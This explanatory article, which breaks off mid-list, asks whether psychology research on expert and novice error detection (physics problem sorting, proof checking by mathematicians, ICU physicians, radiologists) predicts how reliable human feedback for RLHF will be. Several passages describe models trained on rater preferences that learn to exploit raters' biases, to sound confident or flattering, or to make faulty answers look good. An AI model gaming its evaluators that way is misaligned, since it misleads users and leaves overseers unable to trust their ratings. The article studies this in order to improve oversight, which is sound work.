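# Expert and novice evaluators: does research on error detection predict the reliability of human feedback on AI outputs?

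## What does human feedback ask of the people who give it?

Human feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons and corrections that people give on an AI model's outputs, which developers use to train and test models. Some evaluators are crowd workers, whom companies recruit online for short paid tasks and who usually have no training in the subject they judge. Others are domain experts, such as physicians, lawyers and mathematicians, who have professional training or long practice in the subject. "Lay rater" is a broader term than "crowd worker" and covers anyone without such expertise in the subject being judged, so a cardiologist who grades an answer about tax law is a lay rater for that task.

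Psychologists have spent decades comparing how experts and novices classify problems, notice errors and judge quality. Nearly all of that research concerns things people made. Whether it predicts who will give reliable feedback on AI outputs is an open question, and it matters because a model trained on that feedback learns the raters' mistakes.

### From one choice to a changed model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer takes a language model that already writes fluent text, has it generate two answers to the same prompt, and shows both to a rater, who picks the better one. The record of this judgement contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but usually not the reason for the choice.

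From many thousands of such records the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores imply that raters pick each answer half the time, and a lead of 0.85 for answer A implies that they pick it about 70% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

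The original model then goes back into training. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. No person reads most of the new answers. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023), which describes the early use of this method on summaries, explains that the reward model automates human feedback so that developers can scale it up.

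Suppose the prompt asks for the dose of a drug. Answer A is fluent and confident but gives the wrong dose, while answer B gives the right dose in a clumsy, hesitant paragraph. Raters who know the dose pick B, but those who don't have to go by surface features, which are visible properties such as fluency that need not bear on correctness, and A looks better on those. If seven in ten raters pick A, the reward model learns to score A about 0.85 higher, because nothing in the records marks the dose as wrong.

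The next stage enlarges the raters' slight lean towards the wrong answer. Under the standard form of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the model's original odds of A over B by e^(0.85/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.25, for illustration, that factor is about 30. A model that began with even odds between the two answers would then give the wrong dose 97% of the time.

If the raters had guessed at random, A and B would have earned equal scores, and training would not have penalized the error. Training rewards a missed error when it comes with something raters like. This is systematic error, which goes in the same direction across raters or items, so averaging does not remove it. Ten times as many raters of the same kind would only produce a more precise estimate of the 0.85. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns more generally that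 RLHF may reinforce behaviour that exploits human biases and blind spots. Missed errors can also have a more mundane cause. *Methodological reflections* suggests that when researchers find false statements in a trained model's summaries, a likely cause is that the human trainers lacked the motivation to look for errors.

### What people still judge in 2026

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists RLHF among modern approaches, alongside direct preference optimisation and Constitutional AI. Direct preference optimisation trains the main model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the rater's job is unchanged. In Constitutional AI, people write principles and a model judges answers against them, so the model supplies much of the feedback. The paper's objection to all three is that reward models, preference data and written principles are stand-ins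 for what people want, and each can fail to capture it.

In programming, a computer can do much of the checking by testing whether a program compiles and prints the right output, so a model can improve by trial and error without a rater. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that few other fields have such clear tests. No objective test settles whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good, for example. AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria or error types that an evaluator applies one by one. A worker whom the feature calls Katya joined several hundred people on one such project. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then ideal answers, then a detailed list of what made each answer ideal. A single task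 took hours, and other workers reviewed the result.

Once a rubric exists, a model can use it to grade answers. People then exercise their judgement in choosing the criteria, and if the rubric's author did not anticipate an error, the model can miss it in every answer it grades.

People still rate outputs directly. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, for the technology news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Part of their job is to make the chatbot less sycophantic, or less prone to flatter users. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. Katya did similar work on her second project, judging whether a chatbot had followed instructions and struck a suitable tone, often in conversations with users in Malaysia and Vietnam who seemed to be practising their English.

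Some human raters may be training automated systems to replace them. In September 2025 Slashdot, quoting WIRED, reported that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, seemed to be using human raters to train a system that would rate responses automatically. Such a system can miss the same errors as the people who trained it. After a model's release, automated monitors can flag suspicious behaviour for a person to review. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* notes that this improves detection but is hard to scale.

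### Who the raters are

Much of the workforce comes through brokers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which supply programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day per contractor.

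Advertised rates are much higher than this average might suggest. The advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor's site was for copywriting work at $45 an hour or more. A Mercor listing cited in InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) offered experienced financial advisers and holders of professional finance qualifications $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds a portfolio, profiles risk and plans withdrawals in retirement. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports $100 or more for specialised professionals, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 for lawyers. An hourly rate is a poor guide to income, though, because the work may not last. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. At the low end, Yang (2026), in *An AI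 job boom?*, describes companies offloading data labelling onto marginalised workers around the world under exploitative conditions.

Screening relies on credentials and interviews. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned Katya about her résumé. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. Contrary Research, the publishing arm of an investment firm, describes the interview as a 20-minute video call that candidates may retake up to three times. Some roles add written exercises in which candidates analyse AI responses with a rubric. These exercises resemble the job much more than the interview does, since a person can talk well about a subject and still miss an error in a response about it.

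A credential also helps only when the task uses the skills behind it. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes four journalists who took such work. Darius Osborne checks AI-generated videos for Meta, labelling visual glitches and inappropriate content, and feels that he uses no journalism skills. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI, where she traced how the chatbot Grok had reached its answers and corrected invented facts, and she found that many of her reporting skills carried over. Bisma Farooq anonymised images and flagged incorrect language, and was paid by the task. Bettina Blass wrote the rules for a tool that turns press releases into news articles, and she thinks this work requires knowing the basics of journalism. Four people are too few to generalise from, but a company could truthfully say that journalists had trained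 its model in all four cases, however much or little the work used their skills.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* points out that even the best human experts know only one narrow area, while hard tasks may require knowledge of several. An expert in one field may be able to rule out an option without knowing which of the others is right.

Raters may also submit ratings without evaluating the outputs themselves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on September 22 that contractors who worked on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. One admitted to using AI and shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said that employers had caught "tons"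 of people in a group of thousands. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

The report covers training work in general, writing as well as rating, and relies on a handful of anonymous people, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. In an older study, according to The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources*, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, asked crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical texts and concluded that AI had produced between 33 and 46 percent of the summaries. That was the kind of tedious writing task people like to hand to a chatbot, so the figure may not apply to a quick choice between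 two answers.

Detection of chatbot use may be improving. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the survey platform Prolific tested its own checker on 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people, and the checker classified every one correctly. But a survey completed entirely by a chatbot is easier to detect than a professional's occasional use of one. One document that Cox obtained forbids OpenAI contractors who review other contractors' work to use detection tools, on the grounds that the tools are unreliable, and instructs them to judge by the overall pattern.

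### How to score a rater

Those reviewers and Prolific's checker have the same basic task as someone who looks for mistakes in an AI answer, which is to separate bad items from good ones. An evaluator can miss errors, which lowers the hit rate (the share of real errors flagged), or flag correct items, which raises the false-alarm rate (the share of correct items flagged). Judging an evaluator takes both rates, because anyone can reach a perfect hit rate by flagging everything.

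Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, which is how well an evaluator tells faulty items from sound ones, apart from any general readiness to object:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the evaluator cannot tell good from bad. A separate measure, the response criterion, is how much evidence an evaluator needs before calling something an error. A common formula for it is c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], and a higher value means the evaluator is less ready to object.

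Take two invented reviewers, Ines and Paul, who each read the same 100 answers. Fifty contain an error.

| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers flagged, of 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Sound answers flagged, of 50 | 5 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 0.59 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.22 | −0.55 |

A study that counted only the errors they caught would call them equals. Yet when Ines objects she is right 40 times in 45, and Paul only 40 times in 70. The difference carries over to comparisons of the kind that train a reward model. There the rater has to pick one answer, so a general readiness to object no longer matters much, and the standard theory predicts how often a rater will choose a sound answer over a faulty one that is otherwise just as good: about 93% of the time for Ines and 66% for Paul. (Prolific's checker, with every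 hit and no false alarms, would have an infinite d′. Analysts nudge perfect scores slightly inwards before they apply the formula.)

All of this requires someone to know which answers are faulty. Developers often don't know, so they use inter-rater agreement instead, which is the extent to which evaluators give the same judgements. Raw agreement overstates how consistent evaluators are, because two people who approve most answers will often agree by chance. The statistic kappa corrects for this. If two raters each approve 80 of the same 100 answers, they would be expected to agree on 68 by chance alone. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead.

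Agreement is different from validity, which is how well a judgement matches what it is meant to measure. If ten raters all prefer an answer that confidently gives the wrong dose, they agree perfectly, but their judgements are not valid measures of correctness. The gap between agreement and validity grows as tasks get harder. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which human approval does not indicate correctness on open-ended tasks that people struggle to supervise.

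### Raters who know less than the model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, includes this situation in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda. The agenda assumes that the model has more expertise on the task than the people who rate its outputs. It also assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory establish, even if the raters cannot see it at the time. For example, a judge may read code without being able to tell whether it will run. The question is how to get good outputs from a model trained on the judgements of people with limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

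The agenda presents this as a design problem and draws on Irving and Askell's 2019 case for bringing social scientists into AI safety. Many of its proposed experiments test ways to get more reliable feedback from the same raters. Developers might give more weight to confident judgements, provided the raters are well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. They might also pool several judgements, let raters discuss a case first, or vary the time allowed. Non-experts can judge whether to believe an expert partly from tone, confidence and crispness, and another question in the agenda is whether similar signals exist for AI models. A confident tone would be an unreliable signal if training had rewarded the model for sounding confident, as in the drug dose case.

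Such work is part of scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to help people judge outputs that they could not judge reliably on their own. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives two reasons for these methods: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and some outputs, such as summaries of whole books or complex code, are hard for people to evaluate at all.

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, divide the problem into five bottlenecks: biased judgements that shift with context, values that are disputed and differ between people, the limited amount of output anyone can attend to, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and "expertise-limited verification". Hiring domain experts most obviously addresses the last, because raters cannot confirm what they do not understand. It is much less clear that expertise relieves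 the other four, since experts also have limited attention and professional qualifications do not settle disputes over values.

*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a companion text by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, examines what human feedback signals measure. It notes that decades of research have documented systematic distortions in how people evaluate options. For instance, an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and an arbitrary number can pull their estimates towards it. Researchers have rarely applied this literature to the evaluation of open-ended text. It is similarly unclear how well findings on expertise transfer to this task, and a prediction that "experts do better" would be too vague to help anyone choose raters.

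A useful prediction has to give the size of the expert advantage, preferably in sensitivity, so that raters who simply object more often don't appear more skilled. A developer choosing between one lawyer at $400 an hour and several lay raters for the same money needs to know whether the gap between them is similar to the gap between Ines and Paul or a tenth of that. Statistical models that combine ratings from people of unequal skill also use this estimate.

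To predict how reliable human feedback will be, research on error detection has to identify which kinds of error experts and novices each miss. Two pools of raters could both have a hit rate of 0.80 but miss different kinds of error. In the first pool, each rater misses a random fifth of the errors, so a second rater will often catch what the first one missed. In the second, every rater catches all the arithmetic errors but misses all the invented citations, which make up a fifth of the errors. The hit rate doesn't reveal this difference, and training a model on the second pool's choices would not discourage it from inventing citations.

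Research also has to identify when experts lose their advantage over novices. This might happen when they are tired, when the question falls just outside their specialty, or when the model knows more than they do. AISI's agenda starts from the last condition, which older studies had little occasion to examine because their experts judged other people's work.

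## How do experts and novices see the same problem differently?

Raters have to recognise what kind of problem an answer should solve before they can tell whether it is right. Experts and novices often differ at this step. The classic evidence comes from a physics study, *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), in which people sorted textbook problems without solving them.

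### Sorting by objects or by laws

The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person received 24 problems on index cards and grouped them by similarity of solution. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not work the problems out. They then sorted the cards again and explained their groups.

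Experts and novices made similar numbers of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, and both groups nearly reproduced their own piles on the second try. Experts took longer on the first try, about 45 seconds per problem against 30. The groups differed in what they based their piles on. Six of the eight novices had a pile for springs, four had one for inclined planes and three had one for pulleys. Six of the eight experts had a pile for Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), six had one for energy principles and six had one for momentum. The two groups shared only five of 20 category labels.

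The novices sorted the problems by surface features, while the experts sorted them by deep structure, the principle or relation that determines how to solve a problem or whether an answer is right. For example, seven of the eight novices grouped a problem about a block on a ramp with another problem about a block on a ramp. Six of the eight experts grouped it with a problem about a spring that pushes a block across a flat table, because both can be solved by considering energy.

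A surface feature can also be a technical term. For a second sorting task, Chi and colleagues assembled 20 problems in which those with the same objects could require different physical laws. One novice, H.P., labelled two of them "Conservation of Energy". Both mentioned energy, but the main principle in each was conservation of momentum.

This second sort is weaker evidence than the first, since the report shows one person at each level of training. A graduate student classified four problems differently from the researchers, and a professor only one. But the professor had already spent considerable time working out how to solve the same problems for another experiment, so the comparison overstates his advantage.

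### Two ramps, two questions

H.P. put three ramp problems in one pile called "Inclined plane". The professor put one of them under conservation of energy and the other two under force laws. A pair of problems from a later study, *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task* (Mason and Singh, 2011), helps explain why someone would separate problems that look so similar.

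In both problems, you slide from rest down each of two frictionless ramps of the same height, one at 45° and the other at 60°. One problem is to find your speed at the bottom of each ramp, and the other is to find how long each slide takes.

Conservation of energy gives the speed. The potential energy lost, mgh, equals the kinetic energy gained, ½mv², so v = √(2gh), which does not depend on the angle. If the ramps are 5 metres high and g is rounded to 10 m/s², the speed is 10 m/s on both.

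The energy conservation equation does not include time, so to find the time the solver needs the acceleration along the ramp, g sin θ, and the ramp's length, h / sin θ. Together they give t = √(2h/g) / sin θ, which is about 1.41 seconds on the 45° ramp and 1.15 seconds on the 60° ramp.

Someone who sorts by objects puts these two problems together. An expert who thinks of energy first will separate them. (The split isn't compulsory. The equations of motion solve both problems, and Mason and Singh accepted either method for the speed question.)

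A chatbot might answer the question about time by saying that the ramps have the same height, so by conservation of energy both slides end at the same speed and therefore take equally long. Every step but the last is true, and the answer cites a real law that often applies to ramps. A rater who knows only that ramp problems often involve energy has little reason to object.

### What comes attached to a category

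Experts' problem categories seem to include knowledge of which principles apply and when. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes each to say everything they could about labels such as "inclined plane". H.P., a novice, talked about the angle, the block's mass and height, and the coefficients of friction. He mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, and not as a method. M.G., an expert, began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and gave the conditions under which each applies.

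The researchers then rewrote these statements as if–then rules. One of the other expert's rules was to use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth, and the work done by friction if it is not. The "then" part of the novices' rules was mostly a quantity to find, such as the mass of the block, and a few of H.P.'s rules had no "then" part.

In the last experiment, two physicists who had often taught mechanics and two novices with an A in the subject described how they would approach each problem. The novices pointed to friction, gravity and pulleys. The physicists pointed to features the problem often did not state, such as a clear before and after or the absence of outside forces. On average, one physicist made a first guess at the principle after reading a fifth of the problem and used the rest to test it.

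The experts drew more than the novices did from largely the same words. When Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the graduate students circled fewer words, almost all of which the novices had circled too.

This suggests how an expert might catch a mistake. If recognising a principle also brings its conditions to mind, an expert who sees conservation of mechanical energy applied to a rough ramp would already be thinking of the condition it breaks. A novice who has learned only to use energy conservation for ramp problems would have no condition to check. This mechanism is plausible, but the 1981 experiments did not test it because nobody in them had to judge a wrong solution.

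The idea that experts rely on stored patterns draws heavily on chess research. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position for a few seconds and had them rebuild it from memory, and William Chase and Herbert Simon developed the method further in the 1970s. Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, reports that after seeing about 25 pieces from a real game for 5 to 10 seconds, an expert can usually put back about 90% of them and a novice 20–25%. If the pieces are placed at random, the expert drops to roughly the novice's level. Experts do better on real positions because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, not because they have better memories in general. An expert rater's advantage might shrink in the same way when an answer is wrong in an unfamiliar way.

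In medicine, Henk Schmidt and Henny Boshuizen argued that practice also reorganizes what a person knows. A student works from symptoms to a diagnosis through a long chain of physiology. After years with patients, a physician has grouped much of that chain under a clinical concept such as sepsis, and works through the steps only when a case is puzzling. Their theory explains why advanced students often recall more details of a written case than experienced physicians do, even though the physicians diagnose better. A physician might therefore see at once that a chatbot's diagnosis is wrong but miss a detail that a student would have noticed.

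### How well the finding holds up

Experts and novices differ less sharply than the 1981 sorting task suggests. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, 1989) found that experts relied mainly on deep structure to decide whether two problems had similar solutions, but that surface similarity also clearly hurt their performance. Novices relied mainly on surface features but could use deep structure under certain conditions. Among novices with the same amount of experience, those who reasoned more from principles sorted more like experts and scored higher at solving problems. A rater's years of training are therefore only a rough guide to how that rater reads a problem.

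A year earlier, much the same research group had described its test in *Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise* (Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues, 1988). Students read a model problem and two others, then chose which of the two had the more similar solution. Only one shared the model's principle. That problem alone looked like the model in a quarter of the items, the other problem alone did in another quarter, both did in a third quarter, and neither did in the rest. Students who judged only by appearance would get the first quarter right, the second wrong and, on average, half of the remaining items right. They would therefore score 50% overall, the same as by guessing. The 42 students, all with a B or better in university physics, averaged 60%.

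Mason and Singh ran a much larger sorting study, with 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors. The introductory students came from one calculus-based course and two algebra-based courses. This table compares the calculus students, the closest match to the 1981 novices, with the original groups.

| Share of people who used the category | 1981 novices (8) | 1981 experts (8) | Mason and Singh's calculus students (180) |
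|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 75% | 25% | 30% |
| Inclined planes | 50% | 0% | 18% |
| Pulleys | 37.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Newton's second law | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| Energy principles | 0% | 75% | 73% |
| Momentum principles | 25% | 75% | 64% |

On energy and momentum, the newer students resemble the 1981 experts more than the 1981 novices. Chance in a small sample can't explain the difference between the newer students and the 1981 novices. If 73% of such students use energy principles, the probability that none of eight randomly chosen students would use them is about 3 in 100,000.

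The problems were different, though, and the newer set had fewer springs and pulleys. Mason and Singh could recover only seven of the original problems, which they gave to one of the algebra classes as part of a set of 25. On those seven, 18% of the class used Newton's second law as a category and 31% used energy principles. None of the 1981 novices had used either.

Mason and Singh suggest that the 1981 volunteers may have taken mechanics long before and forgotten it, but the original technical report describes them as having just completed the course. Wolf suggests that physics teaching may have changed, perhaps because of the 1981 study itself. Most of the original problems are gone, so the question probably can't be settled.

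Mason and Singh's later study makes it hard to treat novices and experts as two distinct groups. They scored a category as good if it was based on the physics principles needed for the solution. The calculus students put 34.4% of the problems in good categories, and the algebra students 18.7%. Many calculus students did as well as graduate students, and graduate students were much closer to calculus students than to professors. If professors are the real experts, the 1981 study compared beginners with people who were only partway to expertise.

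The label someone gives a pile of problems can also understate what they know. One interviewed student saw that Newton's law applied but chose the label "friction" because he found "force" too vague.

Wolf looked at how much the result depends on the choice of problems. He had 18 professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems, and measured how much each person's piles differed from everyone else's. The largest source of variation was sorting style, which had little to do with physics. Some people, whom Wolf calls stackers, made a few big piles and often put a problem in more than one, while spreaders made many small piles. Expertise was the second-largest source of variation.

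Wolf then repeated the analysis on hundreds of thousands of small subsets of the 50 problems. Some subsets separated professors from novices almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The subsets that worked best drew on a wide range of textbook chapters and asked for different kinds of work, such as outlining a strategy as well as calculating. They also contained easier problems, since problems that baffle everybody do little to distinguish experts from novices. All of these subsets came from a single sort of the full set, so people might have behaved differently if given only ten cards. Still, the result fits an earlier case that Wolf describes. A researcher named Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from two sets of ordinary textbook problems but reproduced the expert pattern with two sets he had built for the purpose. Wolf adds that, according to an informal survey of physics education researchers,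 attempts to repeat the 1981 study fail more often than not, and the failures go unpublished.

So the effect is real, but it occurs only when a problem's appearance conflicts with its underlying principle and the experts are able to solve it.

### What this predicts for ratings

If raters read answers the way people sort problems, a lay rater will reward an answer that resembles a good answer to that type of question, while an expert will respond more to whether it applies the right principle. H.P.'s two "energy" problems suggest that vocabulary is part of this resemblance, so a lay rater may favor an answer that names an impressive law even if the law does not apply.

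The design that Mestre and colleagues used makes the prediction more precise. In a hypothetical set of 100 comparisons between a correct answer and a faulty one, the correct answer looks better in 50, the two look equally good in 30, and the faulty one looks better in 20. A rater who judges only by appearance picks the correct answer in all of the 50, half of the 30 and none of the 20, for a total of 65. A flawless expert picks the correct answer in all 100. Real experts would do somewhat worse, especially on the last 20, if the effect that Hardiman and colleagues found carries over.

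Now suppose the model learns to make nearly everything it writes look good. In 80 of the 100 comparisons the two answers look equally good, and the remaining 20 split evenly. The rater's score falls to 50, no better than a coin toss, although the rater has not changed. A single figure for "the expert advantage" would therefore mean little without a description of the answers being compared. Direct studies of how lay people rate fluent AI text are needed to test whether real raters behave like this.

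AI answers may also fail in ways that this research doesn't cover. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking did not sort 60 introductory exam questions the way novices do. The test covered only one model and one set of questions. But if a model usually picks the right principle, most of its errors will be in carrying out the solution, and experts will catch few of them by checking the principle.

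Sorting problems is a different task from finding errors. A sorter decides which principle a problem calls for, while a rater reads a finished answer, which may use the right principle and still contain a sign error. Skill at one task does not necessarily bring skill at related ones. Mestre and colleagues trained 14 of their students with software that made them choose a principle before doing anything else. After five one-hour sessions, the students' scores on the similarity test rose from 56% to 66%, while two comparison groups did not improve. Yet all three groups gained about the same amount, roughly ten percentage points, at solving problems. Experiments that plant errors in finished work are a more direct guide to what raters will catch.

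Even the professors in Mason and Singh's study sometimes categorized a problem under the wrong principle. When the researchers asked some of them to reconsider or to outline a solution, those professors corrected themselves. A professor who approves a chatbot's answer at a glance could make the same kind of mistake, and might notice it only by working through the problem.

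## Do experts catch more errors than novices, and which ones?

Experts usually catch more errors than novices, but their advantage depends on the type of error, and for some types they have none. The best evidence comes from studies in which people review finished work containing known errors, which either the researchers planted or other specialists had already found. The researchers can then count the errors each reader missed.

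### Mathematicians and students check the same proofs

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock compared 12 research mathematicians with 18 first-year mathematics students at Loughborough University. The students had already taken two semesters of proof-based mathematics, so they were not lay people. Each participant read six short arguments on a screen, with no time limit, and decided whether each was a valid proof. Hidden cameras recorded where they looked.

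Three of the arguments contained clear mistakes. One was meant to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too, but its second line assumed that n is a multiple of 3. Only seven of the 18 students rejected it. Another was meant to prove that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. It relied on the claim that every number with that remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder, which is false because 9 has that remainder but its only prime factor, 3, does not. Ten students rejected that one. Across the three flawed arguments, the students were right in 26 of 54 judgements (48%) and the mathematicians in 36 of 36.

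The other three arguments had no clear mistake. Inglis and Alcock thought their validity was open to dispute and did not score the answers as right or wrong. The mathematicians rejected these arguments half the time and the students 52% of the time. So the mathematicians rejected arguments twice as often when there was a clear mistake, while the students rejected about half in both cases.

Five of the 12 mathematicians and seven of the 18 students rejected one of the disputed arguments, a clumsy but sound proof that earlier researchers had nicknamed "The Real Thing". If those rejections count as false alarms, sensitivity (d′) is about 2.4 for the mathematicians and 0.2 for the students. These figures are rough because they rest on a single sound proof, but they suggest that the mathematicians were much better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones, and not just more inclined to reject proofs.

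The mathematicians and students took about the same time overall. Both groups looked at the formulas for roughly six minutes in total, but the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, which contain most of the logic. They also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra moves were between neighbouring lines.

Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that links one line to the next, so they counted how often readers of the primes argument went back one line and then returned. The mathematicians made 14.9 more of these moves at steps that needed a justification than at steps that did not, and the students made 5.0 more. But six steps needed a justification and only two did not, so anyone who moved between lines more often, for any reason, would probably show a larger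 difference too. Still, the result fits the physics sorting studies, in which novices attended to what was on the page and experts to the underlying principle.

### What mathematicians let through

Mathematicians do not examine every step closely. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight of them to think aloud while checking arguments in number theory, a field none of them researched. Of the 225 assertions they came across that a reader could reasonably judge, they accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about six.

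That left 77 assertions that they accepted only after some thought. In 15 cases they worked out what amounted to a proper proof, in 33 they relied on an informal argument, and in 19 they tried examples. Twice, a single example was enough to convince them. While checking a claim about all whole numbers, one mathematician said that 6 was 2 cubed times 3, which is 24, and carried on, but the slip did no harm because the claim was true.

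Seven of the eight began by checking the structure of an argument, mainly by asking what it assumed. When they saw that an argument had assumed its own conclusion, they rejected it immediately. This may be why the mathematicians at Loughborough found that kind of error so easy to spot.

Some of Weber's mathematicians also said they first read through a proof for the big picture and then went back for the details. The eye movements in the later study do not support this, since its mathematicians had used half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements did not match that description. Experts' own accounts are therefore a doubtful basis for instructions on how to check an answer.

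The eight mathematicians in Weber's study disagreed most about an argument that went straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is correct because 3 is prime, but the argument does not give that reason. Five mathematicians rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said it depended on what the student who wrote it had already learned. All eight could fill the gap themselves, but they disagreed about whether the student should have filled it.

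The same argument was one of the three disputed arguments at Loughborough, where 14 of the 18 students rejected it but only seven of the 12 mathematicians did. The difference could be due to chance, but it may also mean that someone who knows enough to supply a missing reason is more willing to forgive its absence.

Experts can also raise objections that a novice would not think of. Another disputed argument derived the integral of 1/x using a limit, and the Loughborough mathematicians split six to six. One who objected pointed out that the definitions of logarithms and exponentials were unclear, so she could not tell which of their properties could be assumed. Her objection would count as a false alarm if the scoring sheet listed the argument as valid.

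Mathematicians agree much more about standard proofs than about computer-assisted or visual ones. In an online study reported by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), nearly 100 mathematicians judged five arguments. More than 98% agreed that two textbook-style proofs were valid and that an argument based only on examples was not. Only 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof, and 39% accepted a purely visual one.

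Who wrote a proof also affects how experts check it. Six of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study said they would not check a colleague's proof in the same way as a student's. Four said they would be quicker to assume a dubious step was wrong in a student's work, which means they change their response criterion depending on who wrote the proof.

### Physicians and errors that span a whole case

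In medicine, the type of error that people catch seems to depend on their job as well as their years of experience. In *Recovery at the edge of error*, Patel, Cohen and colleagues (2011) studied critical care physicians using laboratory cases and observations of real work. They compared attending physicians, who are fully qualified and lead the team, with residents, who are still in specialist training. Both groups made, noticed and corrected errors. The attending physicians were better at detecting errors that required them to integrate several elements of a case, while the errors that residents detected were more often procedural.

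For example, a treatment plan may give a normal adult dose of a drug when a blood test earlier in the notes shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. Neither entry is wrong by itself, so someone who checks the plan line by line can approve all of it. A missing signature or a skipped daily test is easier to find with a routine check. *Error Recovery in the Wilderness of ICU* (Patel, Shine and Almoosa, 2014) attributes the difference to the division of work between attending physicians, who make the top-level decisions, and residents, who handle patients' day-to-day problems.

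Experts caught more errors than novices but were still unreliable. In the laboratory experiments, individual physicians identified fewer than half of the planted errors. Teams on simulated ward rounds did better because members checked one another, but as they kept talking they also introduced new errors, some of which nobody corrected.

Patel and colleagues also describe a pilot study in which researchers followed one attending physician, one resident and one medical student around an intensive care unit. The attending physician detected 18 errors and corrected 15, the resident detected 13 and corrected eight, and the student detected eight and corrected two. The attending physician worked fast and confidently, often making mistakes but correcting them quickly. The study had only one person at each level, and each encountered different errors, so these counts only illustrate the pattern.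 But they suggest that experience helps even more with fixing an error than with noticing it, which matters when raters have to write corrections as well as choose between answers.

### Looking at an error without reporting it

Radiologists sometimes look straight at a tumour and don't report it. In the 1970s Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine began to sort such misses by tracking the eyes of radiologists as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small spots that can be early signs of lung cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* explains their scheme:

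- **Search error:** the radiologist never looks at the nodule.
- **Recognition error:** the radiologist looks at it, or within 2.8 degrees of it, for less than 600 milliseconds, apparently without picking it out from the background.
- **Decision error:** the radiologist looks for longer than that but still does not report it.

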